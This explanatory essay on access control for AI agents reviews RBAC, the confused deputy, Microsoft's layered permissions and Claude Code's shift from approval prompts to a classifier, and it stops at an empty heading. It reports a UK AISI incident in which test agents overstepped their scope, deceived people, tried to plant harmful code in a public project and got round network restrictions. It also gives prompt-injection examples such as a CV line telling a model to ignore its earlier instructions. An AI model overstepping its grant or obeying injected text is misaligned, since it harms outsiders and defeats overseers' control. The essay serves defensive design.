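# Decision-level security for AI agents that choose their own actions

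## What is checked when a user clicks and when an agent decides

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which data, such as whether an employee may open a file or a customer may cancel an order. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) reviews sixty years of access-control designs and finds that they all assume trusted program code fixes in advance which requests can occur. A person chooses from the options the program offers, and the security system checks that choice.

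AI agents do not fit that assumption. An agent uses a language model to pursue a goal it is given, choosing which tools to use, in what order and with what inputs. Agents already buy goods, make bookings and send mail for people. An agent can take an action that nobody authorised, and the usual checks will allow it if the agent has the required permissions.

### A click on "delete"

In an ordinary document storage application, an employee logs in with a password, which the application uses to verify who she is (authentication). She selects a file and clicks "delete". Her browser sends the server a message containing a token that identifies her session, the name of the operation and the number of the file. The server then looks up whether she may delete that file (authorisation), and either deletes it or refuses.

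According to OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers from a software-security nonprofit, the lookup must happen on the server, because users can tamper with whatever runs in their own browser. It must also happen on every request and for the specific object, so that a customer cannot read a stranger's account by changing the account number in the web address. If no rule matches, the application should refuse the request.

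The server does not check at any point in this sequence whether the employee wants the file deleted, because her click already expresses that decision. She saw the file's name, a programmer had given the button one function, and the server received the request she chose. In some designs, the user's action also grants permission. *User-Driven Access Control*, a paper on permissions in operating systems, proposes that applications embed special controls belonging to a protected resource such as the camera. Operating the control grants the application access, with no separate permission prompt.

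When a user clicks, only one step lies between what the user decided and what the server does, and a programmer wrote that step beforehand. A click is still imperfect evidence of that decision, because people misclick and a dishonest page can put a false label on a button.

### A goal instead of a click

Now suppose the user asks an assistant to prepare a report from the approved records and send the summary to Alice. The example adapts one in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), where an assistant drafts a report from approved records, gets it reviewed and delivers it to a designated recipient.

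*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent handles a request, using the same loop that drives agents generally. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's words, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something outside the model, such as sending an email or deleting a file. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

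For the report to Alice, the loop might run like this:

1. *Interpret.* The agent settles which records count as approved, how much detail belongs in a summary, and which of two Alices in the company directory the user means.
2. *Plan.* It can process the records on the company's own machines or upload them to a hosted analysis service. Either way a report comes out, but the upload hands the records to another company.
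3. *Call a tool.* The agent fills in the recipient, the text and the attachment. Sending the full report instead of the summary is a matter of one file name.
4. *Read the result.* Back come records, directory entries and error messages. The agent works out which of this text matters and what to do about it.
5. *Revise.* If the email bounces, the agent may try another address, create a shared link, bring in a second agent or go back to the user with a question. It also determines when the task is finished.

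The user typed one sentence and, unless the application shows more, sees one closing message. Between the two, the agent made every choice in the list. Wei and Xiong call each choice of this kind an authorisation decision that the user never sees. This is slightly too broad, because the order in which an agent opens two records it may read anyway affects nobody. But the choice of a hosted service or a second recipient does affect someone, and the outcome does not show which choice the agent made, because Alice gets her summary either way. Zhou and Zhang similarly warn that finishing a task does not establish that the agent stayed within its authority.

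### Two levels of check

*Operation-level security* means checking whether an identified party may perform a given operation on a resource. *Decision-level security* means checking whether someone with the right authority approved the choice to perform that operation for this task and with these details.

When a user clicks "delete", an operation-level check is enough because the user has already made the decision. It is not enough when an agent decides. Suppose the assistant sends the summary to Bob as well as Alice. The mail system finds a valid credential, a sender with permission to send mail and a well-formed address, so it delivers both messages. As Wei and Xiong show, the policy was to send a particular summary to Alice, but the agent's credential allows it to send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. No component verified the recipient. OpenAI's *Agent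 security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

The operation-level check is still necessary. If the user asks for a report on salary records she has no right to read, the request should fail even though the decision is genuinely hers.

"Decision-level security" is not yet a standard term, and other writers divide up the subject differently. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes judging *intent* and examining a planned sequence of actions before any of them runs. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, authorises each action against the *task*. Wei and Xiong prefer *effects*, meaning what an action does in the world, such as reading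 or disclosing data, spending money or changing records. The choice matters because an organisation can write a task down before the agent starts, whereas a system usually has to infer intent, and Silverlock points out that an attacker can distort that inference through the text the agent reads.

Standards bodies had not settled the matter either. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collected public comments on basic questions in February and March for *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment, how an agent might convey the intent behind an action, and how to tie its actions back to a human's authorisation.

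Where somebody can list the details of a task in advance, narrower permissions seem clearly the right alternative to a new kind of check. Silverlock leans towards this approach, because an agent with a smaller capability leaves less to judge. His sample grant lets one agent, for one task, read three named tables for ten minutes, and everything else fails. The equivalent for Alice would be permission to send one message, to one address, with one file. Such a grant amounts to a decision-level check done early, since its details come from the task. However, narrowing permissions does not settle which plan they should fit. Wei and Xiong observe that permissions can match a plan exactly and still be excessive. If the agent plans to use the hosted service, it needs permission to upload the records, although processing them locally would have disclosed nothing.

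### How authority passes to an agent

A *principal* is a party, such as a user, company, agent or service, whose authority a system can represent, limit and audit. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), whose vocabulary the field still uses, describes the principal as the "unit of accountability". When something goes wrong, an investigator wants to trace it to a principal in the log.

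A *permission* is a rule allowing a specific operation or access, such as reading the sales folder. *Authority* is the full range of resources a principal may use and effects it may cause, which can be wider than it appears from any one permission. For example, an agent that may read the sales folder and send email to anyone can disclose the folder's contents to anyone, although no single rule covers disclosure.

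The *grant* is the part of a principal's authority handed to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. The user in the example may be able to open forty folders and message anyone, but her grant for this task covers only the approved records and a message to Alice. An *approval* is an explicit yes, from the user or a designated reviewer, to a sensitive action or a wider grant. To use the hosted service, the agent could stop and request an approval.

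Approval prompts demand users' attention, even if they seem to restore the decision a user makes by clicking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often leave users to choose between answering many prompts and relying on an automatic reviewer, itself a language model, that gives them little insight or control.

An *enforcement point* is where software blocks or allows a request according to policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the check at the tool call, because that is where a plan inside the model becomes an action outside it. Silverlock adds another check at the network to catch connections that never pass through a declared tool. The prompt cannot be an enforcement point, because an instruction never to email outsiders makes such an email less likely but cannot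 block the call if the model produces it anyway.

Security checks also tend to have more gaps than a diagram shows. Bolin notes that the sandbox in OpenAI's coding agent, which restricts file and network access, applies only to the agent's built-in tool for running commands. Tools from other suppliers that the user connects must enforce their own limits.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

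Programmers encountered software that used legitimate permissions for unauthorised purposes long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its system had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX, where it also kept a file of statistics about its own use. To let it write that file, the staff gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

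The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system applied its rule correctly. The compiler had the right to overwrite the billing file and the user did not, so the compiler became a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The compiler had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for which file. Special checks on file names did not help much, because SYSX held other sensitive files and someone might have a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an object that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. This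 would have prevented the overwrite, because the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file and did not have one.

An agent is a deputy of this sort, and it is also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, which is text in a document, web page or tool result that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application for interview.

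His title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which hostile data ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He calls the models "inherently confusable" and recommends using ordinary, predictable software to limit what the system can do once the model has gone wrong.

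In the Alice task, the hostile text could be a line in one of the records reading "also copy Bob". The agent has permission to read the record and to send mail. It has to find Alice's address somewhere, so forbidding it from using anything it reads would not work. Zhou and Zhang distinguish informing a decision from authorising one. A trusted company directory may supply the address of the recipient the user named, but a retrieved document cannot add a recipient.

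### Four answers to "who authorised this?"

**The user** is the most natural candidate. She asked for the summary to go to Alice, so she authorized that recipient. Surapani and colleagues treat the human at the start of a task as the source of legitimate authority, to whom every later action should be traceable. But her request does not mention the hosted service, so it is a poor basis for claiming that she agreed to it.

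The agent may fill such a gap itself. Suppose the email to Alice bounces and the assistant sends the summary to a private address it found in an old message. The only authority for using that address is the agent's own judgement. People do give agents discretion, for instance over the layout of a report, but the authority then comes from those people. Surapani and colleagues therefore do not treat the planning agent as a trusted decision-maker, and want its proposed actions checked against identity, delegation, policy and the origin of the information behind them.

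**The application or its operator** helps determine what the agent may do because it selects the tools, holds the credentials and sets the limits. A company might let its assistant email only colleagues. The owner of an outside service that the agent uses may also have rules. For example, a records website could accept the user's own visits but refuse automated ones.

**A business-process policy** applies to both people and software. For example, a finance department may require a second person to approve any report before it leaves the company, regardless of who wrote or requested it. Such policies often cover a sequence of actions. Tallam gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and later in the same session sends something outside the company. The company may allow each action separately but forbid the combination. A system that judges each request separately can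 miss the violation because it has no record of the earlier reading when the agent sends the message.

These sources of authority can conflict. A user may ask for something the operator prohibits, or an operator may provide a tool that a particular user has no right to use. Zhou and Zhang partly resolve this by having organisational policy limit the permissions a user can grant. If Alice works for a customer and nobody has approved the report, the user's instruction alone does not authorise the assistant to send it, but a mail server that checks only the assistant's credential will still do so.

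## One delegated task checked by role-based access control

A company would commonly use *role-based access control* (RBAC) to give the assistant permission to send mail. RBAC assigns permissions to job roles and roles to people, then checks each request against both assignments. Its designers stated precisely what it checks, so it is easy to see what remains unchecked when an agent picks the operations.

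### Users, roles and permissions

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, proposed RBAC for civilian organisations that the security standards of the time served poorly. Those standards came from the US Department of Defense and offered two kinds of control. Mandatory access control compared a document's classification with a reader's clearance, which suits military secrets. Discretionary access control let users pass on access to whatever they controlled. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that hospital and bank staff do not own the records they work with. A doctor may prescribe medicine but may not pass that permission to a nurse. Under RBAC, an administrator would set access by job, following the organisation's own rules.

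Roles also saved work. Administrators had usually kept a separate access list for each user, which NIST (the US standards institute where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked) describes as costly and prone to error. With roles, the administrator adds a new teller to the teller role and removes her when she leaves. The role seldom changes, because a bank's functions change more slowly than its staff.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, wrote the model down as sets and relations:

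- *U*, *R* and *P* are the sets of users, roles and permissions.
- *User assignment*, UA ⊆ U × R, records which users hold which roles.
- *Permission assignment*, PA ⊆ P × R, records which permissions belong to which roles.
- A *session* is a stretch of work by one user, who activates some or all of her roles in it.

A user can hold many roles and a role can have many users. Permissions and roles relate in the same way. In a session *s*, the user has every permission that belongs to at least one of her active roles:

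P(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s }

The system allows a request if the permission it needs is in P(s). Someone who holds a powerful role can leave it inactive until she needs it, and in the basic model she alone makes that choice. If an agent opens the session for her, the agent chooses which of her roles are active unless the harness has already set them.

In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 design, roles grant permission to run *transactions*, each of which is a program together with the data it can touch, rather than bare rights to read and write. A teller recording a deposit and a supervisor correcting an error need exactly the same read and write access to the same files. They differ only in the program they run and what it writes to the log. Because a programmer has already joined the operations to the data, permission to run the deposit transaction is permission to make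 a deposit and nothing else. An agent with separate tools for reading, uploading and mailing combines them itself while it works, so the role check covers each tool but not what the agent does by combining them.

### Separation of duties

RBAC can also stop one person from completing a sensitive process alone. In the usual example, one employee requests a payment and another approves it. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the *static* version of this restriction with a set of roles and a number *n*, where no user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. If the roles are "requester" and "approver" and *n* = 2, nobody can hold both. The American National Standards Institute adopted NIST's model as a standard in 2004.

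A small office may find the static rule too rigid. Under Ferraiolo and Kuhn's *dynamic* version, the same employee can hold both roles but cannot approve a payment she requested. The system cannot check this from roles alone, because it also needs a record of who requested the payment.

Both versions rely on each person having a single user identifier. Sandhu and colleagues warn that the separation fails if one individual has two. Giving an agent its own identifier can unintentionally create that situation. If an employee requests a payment under her own name and her agent approves it under another, the system records two users, although both steps carry out one person's wishes.

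### What attributes and usage control added

Later designs added more facts to each check. *Attribute-based access control* bases each decision on properties of the user, the resource and the circumstances, such as a file's sensitivity label or the time of day. A company could use it to let analysts upload public records, but not customer records, to an outside service.

*Usage control* then treated authorisation as lasting as long as the use does. Wei and Xiong list its three additions as obligations, mutability and continuity. An obligation is something the user must do, such as accepting a confidentiality notice. Mutability means that use can change the facts behind the decision, as when each download reduces a remaining allowance. Continuity means that the system keeps checking after granting access, so it could stop an upload halfway through if somebody withdrew the approval.

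These designs address some criticisms of roles. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) faults RBAC for largely ignoring the purpose of a request, the sensitivity of the data, earlier actions and who eventually receives the information. An attribute rule can include all of these, and could even include the limits of a single task, such as "for this report, process records only on company machines". But someone has to supply those limits. A file's sensitivity label can come from its owner and the time from a clock, whereas the limits for this report come from a user who typed one sentence and did not mention processing.

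### Two plans for one report

In the earlier example of the report for Alice, the assistant works in a session whose active role is "reporting analyst". The company's analysts handle many kinds of report, so the role lets them read the approved records, read the full customer dataset, run the company's analysis program, upload data to a hosted analysis service and send mail.

The assistant can produce the summary in two ways. In the local plan, it reads the approved records and analyses them on the company's machines. In the hosted plan, which follows an example from Zhou and Zhang, it retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to the outside service. Suppose both summaries are accurate and complete. The user meant the assistant to work on the approved records and send one message to Alice.

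| Action | Plan | Does the role permit it? | Did the user delegate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Local | Yes | Yes |
| Run the company's analysis program | Local | Yes | Yes |
| Read the full customer dataset | Hosted | Yes | No |
| Upload the dataset to the service | Hosted | Yes | No |
| Send the summary to Alice | Both | Yes | Yes |

Role-based access control allows every request in both plans, so the access log for the hosted plan contains no refusals. Alice receives a good summary. The administrator made no mistake in allowing analysts to use the hosted service, because some of them need it for some reports.

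An administrator could fix this within RBAC by moving the upload permission into a separate "external analysis" role and leaving that role inactive for this job. A careful company would do this for an action as serious as disclosing customer data. But the administrator has to foresee the choice, and the next report may involve a different one, such as which colleague reviews the draft. Creating a new role for every task would catch more of these cases, but roles would lose the stability that made them easy to administer.

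### Choosing a plan within the grant

Zhou and Zhang state the missing condition as a problem the agent should solve before it acts. Let *g* be the goal and *q* the quality the result must reach. Π_q(g) is then the set of candidate plans good enough to count as doing the job. For each plan π, A(π) is the set of permissions it requires. *G* is the set of permissions available under the current grant. The agent should find

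π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

The agent should choose an adequate plan whose required permissions all lie within the grant *G*. For the report, *G* contains reading the approved records, running the local program and sending the summary to Alice. The local plan needs exactly these permissions. The hosted plan needs two permissions outside *G*, so the agent has to reject it even though the role includes both.

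A role check applied to a whole plan tests the weaker condition A(π) ⊆ P(s). The grant here allows less than the role does, so a plan can pass the role check and still violate the grant.

If several plans fit, Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent weigh how much access and disclosure each involves, what it costs to run and how much it requires of the user. If none fits, the agent can request a specific extension of the grant, offer a reduced result or ask what the user wants.

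Checking Zhou and Zhang's condition means looking for a plan given the grant, whereas trimming permissions, which is what people usually mean by least privilege, means finding the smallest set of permissions that lets a given plan run. For Ferraiolo and Kuhn, least privilege involves identifying a user's job, working out the minimum privileges it requires and allowing nothing more. That procedure gives a definite answer when a program already determines how people do the job. With an agent, the minimum depends on the plan, so permissions that fit a plan exactly can still be excessive, as Wei and Xiong observed.

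MiniScope, one of the surveyed systems, selects permissions after it receives a proposed plan. Prudentia, another, uses policies and data labels while it forms the plan, so it can avoid an intrusive route before anyone considers granting permission for it. A test that fixes the plan in advance can measure only how closely the permissions fit that plan, so an upload with exactly the permissions it needs would get full marks even if a less intrusive route existed.

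The condition leaves some hard choices open, including where to set the quality threshold *q*. If the hosted service is slightly more accurate and *q* is set just above what the local program can reach, the local plan no longer qualifies and the agent has to ask for a wider grant. Whoever sets the threshold therefore influences how much data the company discloses, perhaps without noticing.

Plans can also be hard to compare. Zhou and Zhang describe a case in which one plan needs sensitive local access and another discloses data to an outside service. Neither plan's permissions include all of the other's, and a company worried about curious employees might rank the two differently from one worried about its suppliers. In such cases, Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting the adequate plans with the drawbacks of each.

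The agent may not know what a plan requires until it has explored its environment. Zhou and Zhang propose authorising a limited exploration first, then a plan based on what the agent finds. For example, the assistant drafting the report might first list the available datasets without opening them.

But most of the difficulty is in setting the contents of the grant, *G*. If the software copies the role's permissions into *G*, the formula accepts the hosted plan too. The formula is a decision-level check only when the contents of *G* come from someone entitled to delegate this task and reflect what that person allowed.

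### What an agent can do, what it is told to be and what it may do

An agent's *ability* is whatever its tools, credentials and network connection let it do. Zhou and Zhang similarly say that a tool's availability shows what an agent can invoke, while authorisation governs what it may do. The assistant can upload the customer dataset, but nobody has authorised it to do so for this report.

Developers often also give an agent a role in the everyday sense, with a line in the prompt telling the model that it is a reporting assistant. This is not an RBAC role, because no enforcement point uses it to decide whether to allow a request. Telling the model that it is the finance director, or that it only writes reports, does not change the agent's permissions.

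Human organisations distinguish between being able to do a job and having authority to do it. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of Jane Doe, who is competent to head several departments but is appointed to head only one. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that authority can lapse while ability and access stay the same. His example is a trading agent that its operator tested and approved for certain market conditions. In a severe market disruption, the agent has the same model and credentials, but the evidence that justified letting it trade alone no longer applies. The operator might then limit it to recommending trades.

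In July 2026, testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, revealed a much more serious gap between what agents could do and what they were authorised to do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks in which agents had to solve a security challenge. In 10 of 122 runs across seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. The worst were attempts to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive people into helping. These attempts failed, partly because a human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

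Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

No agent broke out of the sandbox separating it from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought such an instruction clearly necessary for models whose training was meant to align their behaviour.

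*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. The distinction is useful, but this case does not fit it neatly, because the most active agent also got round some network restrictions affecting GitHub, which hosted the project. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, so neither the operator of the test nor the owner of the outside service had authorised what the agent did. The network let the traffic out because AISI had permitted internet access without distinguishing between fetching a tool and deceiving a stranger.

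The incident is weak evidence about how often agents do this in ordinary work. The actions clustered in a few connected episodes, under settings that are not available to the public. In some runs, faulty prompts led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real. This uncertainty matters less for permissions, because an agent that mistakes a real person for part of an exercise can do as much damage as one that knows the person is real, if both have the same internet access.

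### How much of this is new?

A security engineer could reasonably reply that all of this describes poor use of old principles. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege and a check on every access in 1975. If the assistant should not upload customer data, the company should not have given it permission to, and AISI should not have given a test agent open internet access to download a few tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, added monitoring during runs and redesigned its evaluations before resuming most of them. This supports the engineer's view, because tighter internet access is ordinary operation-level security.

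RBAC's design also leaves room for much of what agents need. Sandhu and colleagues noted in 1996 that a "user" could be an intelligent autonomous agent. They placed control over sequences of operations outside RBAC and expected others to build it on top. Under Ferraiolo and Kuhn's central rule, a user can run a transaction *only if* her role permits it. The role is necessary but not sufficient, so a system can add further conditions. In their example, a trainee holds the supervisor role but can use only some of its transactions.

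Continuous checks also predate agents. Shajari, who proposes a system that uses them, says that dynamic authorisation is not new. Tran and colleagues argue that network engineers already built most of the necessary machinery for other purposes, including networks where a computer cannot contact anything until a central policy grants it a specific destination.

Roles are also still useful as an outer limit on what an agent can do. If the analyst role doesn't include permission to upload, the hosted plan fails regardless of the model's conclusions or any instructions in a hostile document. The check doesn't require inferring what the user meant. An auditor can read the role and know the worst that any agent holding it could do through the systems that enforce it.

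People also make choices, which is perhaps the hardest point to answer for anyone who thinks agents are a special case. A human analyst with the same role could upload the same dataset and RBAC would allow it, a gap that companies lived with for decades.

They could tolerate this gap because other controls filled it. Shajari lists professional judgement, supervision, procedures and the prospect of losing one's job or reputation. An analyst with permission to upload the dataset may still hold back because uploading it seems wrong for a routine summary. Some of these controls have software equivalents, such as a second approval or a pause for human review, but others do not, because an agent has no career to protect and a company cannot assume that it will recognise an exceptional situation. Shajari argues this without testing it, but AISI's account gives it some support. The institute had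 relied on the models' training instead of spelling out the limits, much as an employer might rely on a new colleague's common sense, and in some runs their training was not enough.

The old principles also need information that agents do not provide. Wei and Xiong point out that least privilege presumes a known set of needed permissions, so when an agent writes the plan, someone has to say what the plan may include. Tran and colleagues find a similar limit on the network side: a fixed rule can keep an agent away from an unapproved service, but it cannot stop the agent from sending too much information to an approved one. The engineer is therefore right about most of the mechanisms, but they lack a statement of what this user allowed for this task, and adding more rules to the role does not produce one.

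### A working design at Microsoft

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how far a company can take the older approach. The system controls more than 20 agents that help run a cloud provider's network across hundreds of data centres, where one badly configured device can cause a regional outage. The system had been in use for eight months.

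Each request passes through five layers of permission, and a refusal at any layer stops it. The first layer checks membership of a security group, the second whether the agent may use the tool, and the third whether it may use that particular function. The fourth checks the values the agent has filled in, so a rule can refuse any change to an environment whose name begins with "prod". The fifth checks the circumstances and can, for instance, allow an action only during an active incident and on at most ten devices.

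The agent also carries a combined identity, made up of a token from the person who delegated the work, the agent's own identity and the context of the task. It can do only what all three allow. Under the 1996 model alone, an agent in a user's session would have every permission she had activated, while an agent with its own account might be able to do things she could not.

The strictest rule is that agents may read from the core infrastructure but may not write to it. When an agent concludes that a device needs repair, it hands the job to a *playbook*, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have reviewed and tested. A playbook resembles a transaction of 1992 in that its operations and their order are set in advance. Several people must approve the riskiest changes, and an agent cannot start that process.

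Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes in the eight months. The system blocked all 47 privilege-escalation attempts it detected and refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. The agents regularly tried to call tools outside their scope because the models hallucinated abilities. Most refusals came from the fourth layer, which suggests that tool and function permissions alone would have allowed many overly broad requests.

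These are good results for a system built to check whether an agent's requests break rules. But the agent still decides which permitted records to read, what caused the fault and which playbook to recommend. If it misreads the fault and starts an approved playbook on a healthy device, its request could pass every layer, and the resulting change would presumably not count as an unauthorised write. A human reviewer can catch the error if the company has placed one at an optional review point.

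Malik and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Their rules check input values by matching text patterns, which cannot express every restriction on meaning. For example, a rule can require a data-centre name to begin with certain letters, but it cannot establish that the agent needed to query that data centre. Their per-agent policies also do not fully cover cases where one agent acts on another's output. In addition, an agent may be unable to respond to a fault at night because the person who delegated the task to it has no active session.

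The design would help with the report for Alice, because the company could allow uploads only for certain datasets or only while a certain type of task was open. However, the teams that own the tools set the rules. The team responsible for the hosted service can decide which agents may use it and with what data, but it did not see the user's request for a summary of the approved records.

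## Claude Code: user approval prompts and the classifier replacing them

Microsoft's system relies on rules set by tool owners, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, relied at first on the user's approval. It runs on a programmer's own computer. At launch it could read files freely, but it had to ask the user before it edited a file, ran a command or used the network.

During 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with *auto mode*, in which a second language model, the classifier, decides whether an action may run. Anthropic announced a preview in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By late November, its documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

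### A prompt before every command

When the model produces a tool call, the harness shows the user the command and waits for an answer. The user who set the task therefore authorises each operation with its exact details, which in principle is a complete decision-level check. But this approval means less than choosing to click "delete", because the user is judging a choice the agent made, often a long command they would not have written.

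Users approve nearly every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93% in March, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. These rates alone do not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands.

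Users' settings are more telling. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, which is almost as broad as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. OpenAI found the same habit in its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users had allowed any command beginning with the word "python".

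People pay less attention to each approval prompt as the prompts pile up, a problem usually called *approval fatigue*. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Even attentive users can misjudge an action if the prompt doesn't show its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and filesystems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

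Programmers who check an agent's code carefully do not always check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than developers who did not. The sample was not representative, and heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the result suggests that warning people about the risk probably would not fix the problem.

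A simpler remedy is to prompt users less often. Anthropic added a sandbox that lets commands run without approval as long as they write only inside the project folder and stay off the network, which cut prompts by 84% in internal use. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This style of supervision depends on the user noticing problems, which becomes harder as commands grow more complicated and several agents run at once.

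### Why people may judge a plan better than a command

In *plan mode*, Claude Code explores a project without editing it and then proposes a written plan. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

One likely reason is that a plan describes in ordinary language what will change. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a routine command that deletes old build files and recompiles the program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so it might remove only the build files in one workspace but the source code and the project's history in another. The user would see the same prompt in both. She can also compare a plan with what she asked for, and she does this once, at a pause in the work, instead of answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

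However, the gap between 39% and 3% probably overstates the difference in vigilance. The option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so a programmer who would prefer a different design will reject a safe plan. The 39% figure suggests that people read plans, but it does not establish that they would catch a dangerous step.

A yes-or-no prompt also doesn't tell the agent why the user refused. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems let users distinguish rejecting one action from ruling out a whole approach. For example, a programmer who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may object to deleting that folder or to deleting anything.

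An approved plan protects the user only as far as it limits what the agent does next. In Claude Code, approving a plan moves the session into whichever permission mode the user picks, and that mode's rules then govern each command. The older side panel of Anthropic's browser extension is stricter. Its plan lists the websites Claude will use, and Claude must ask before using any other, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Some coding tools add a later check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes Devin, a commercial coding agent that stops for approval of the plan and again when it submits its changes.

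Deciding permissions in advance does not always help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people without professional software backgrounds write plain-language rules about consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and the rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

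### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. The classifier then judged the same commands.

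Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, from which the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. They disagreed on 806 commands, and the classifier was right about 800 of those.

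The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts.

The study has several limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose, and approving was the quickest way to get on with the work. Anthropic sells the product and paid for the study. Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so the comparison did not test for wrongful blocks, and a program that refused everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent that oversteps while trying to help usually produces something that looks much more like ordinary work.

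The comparison is also with how people typically respond to prompts, not with careful review. Anthropic itself wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The study is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that when a busy person approves an action in the middle of other work, her approval is a poor indicator of whether she decided to allow it.

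### How auto mode decides

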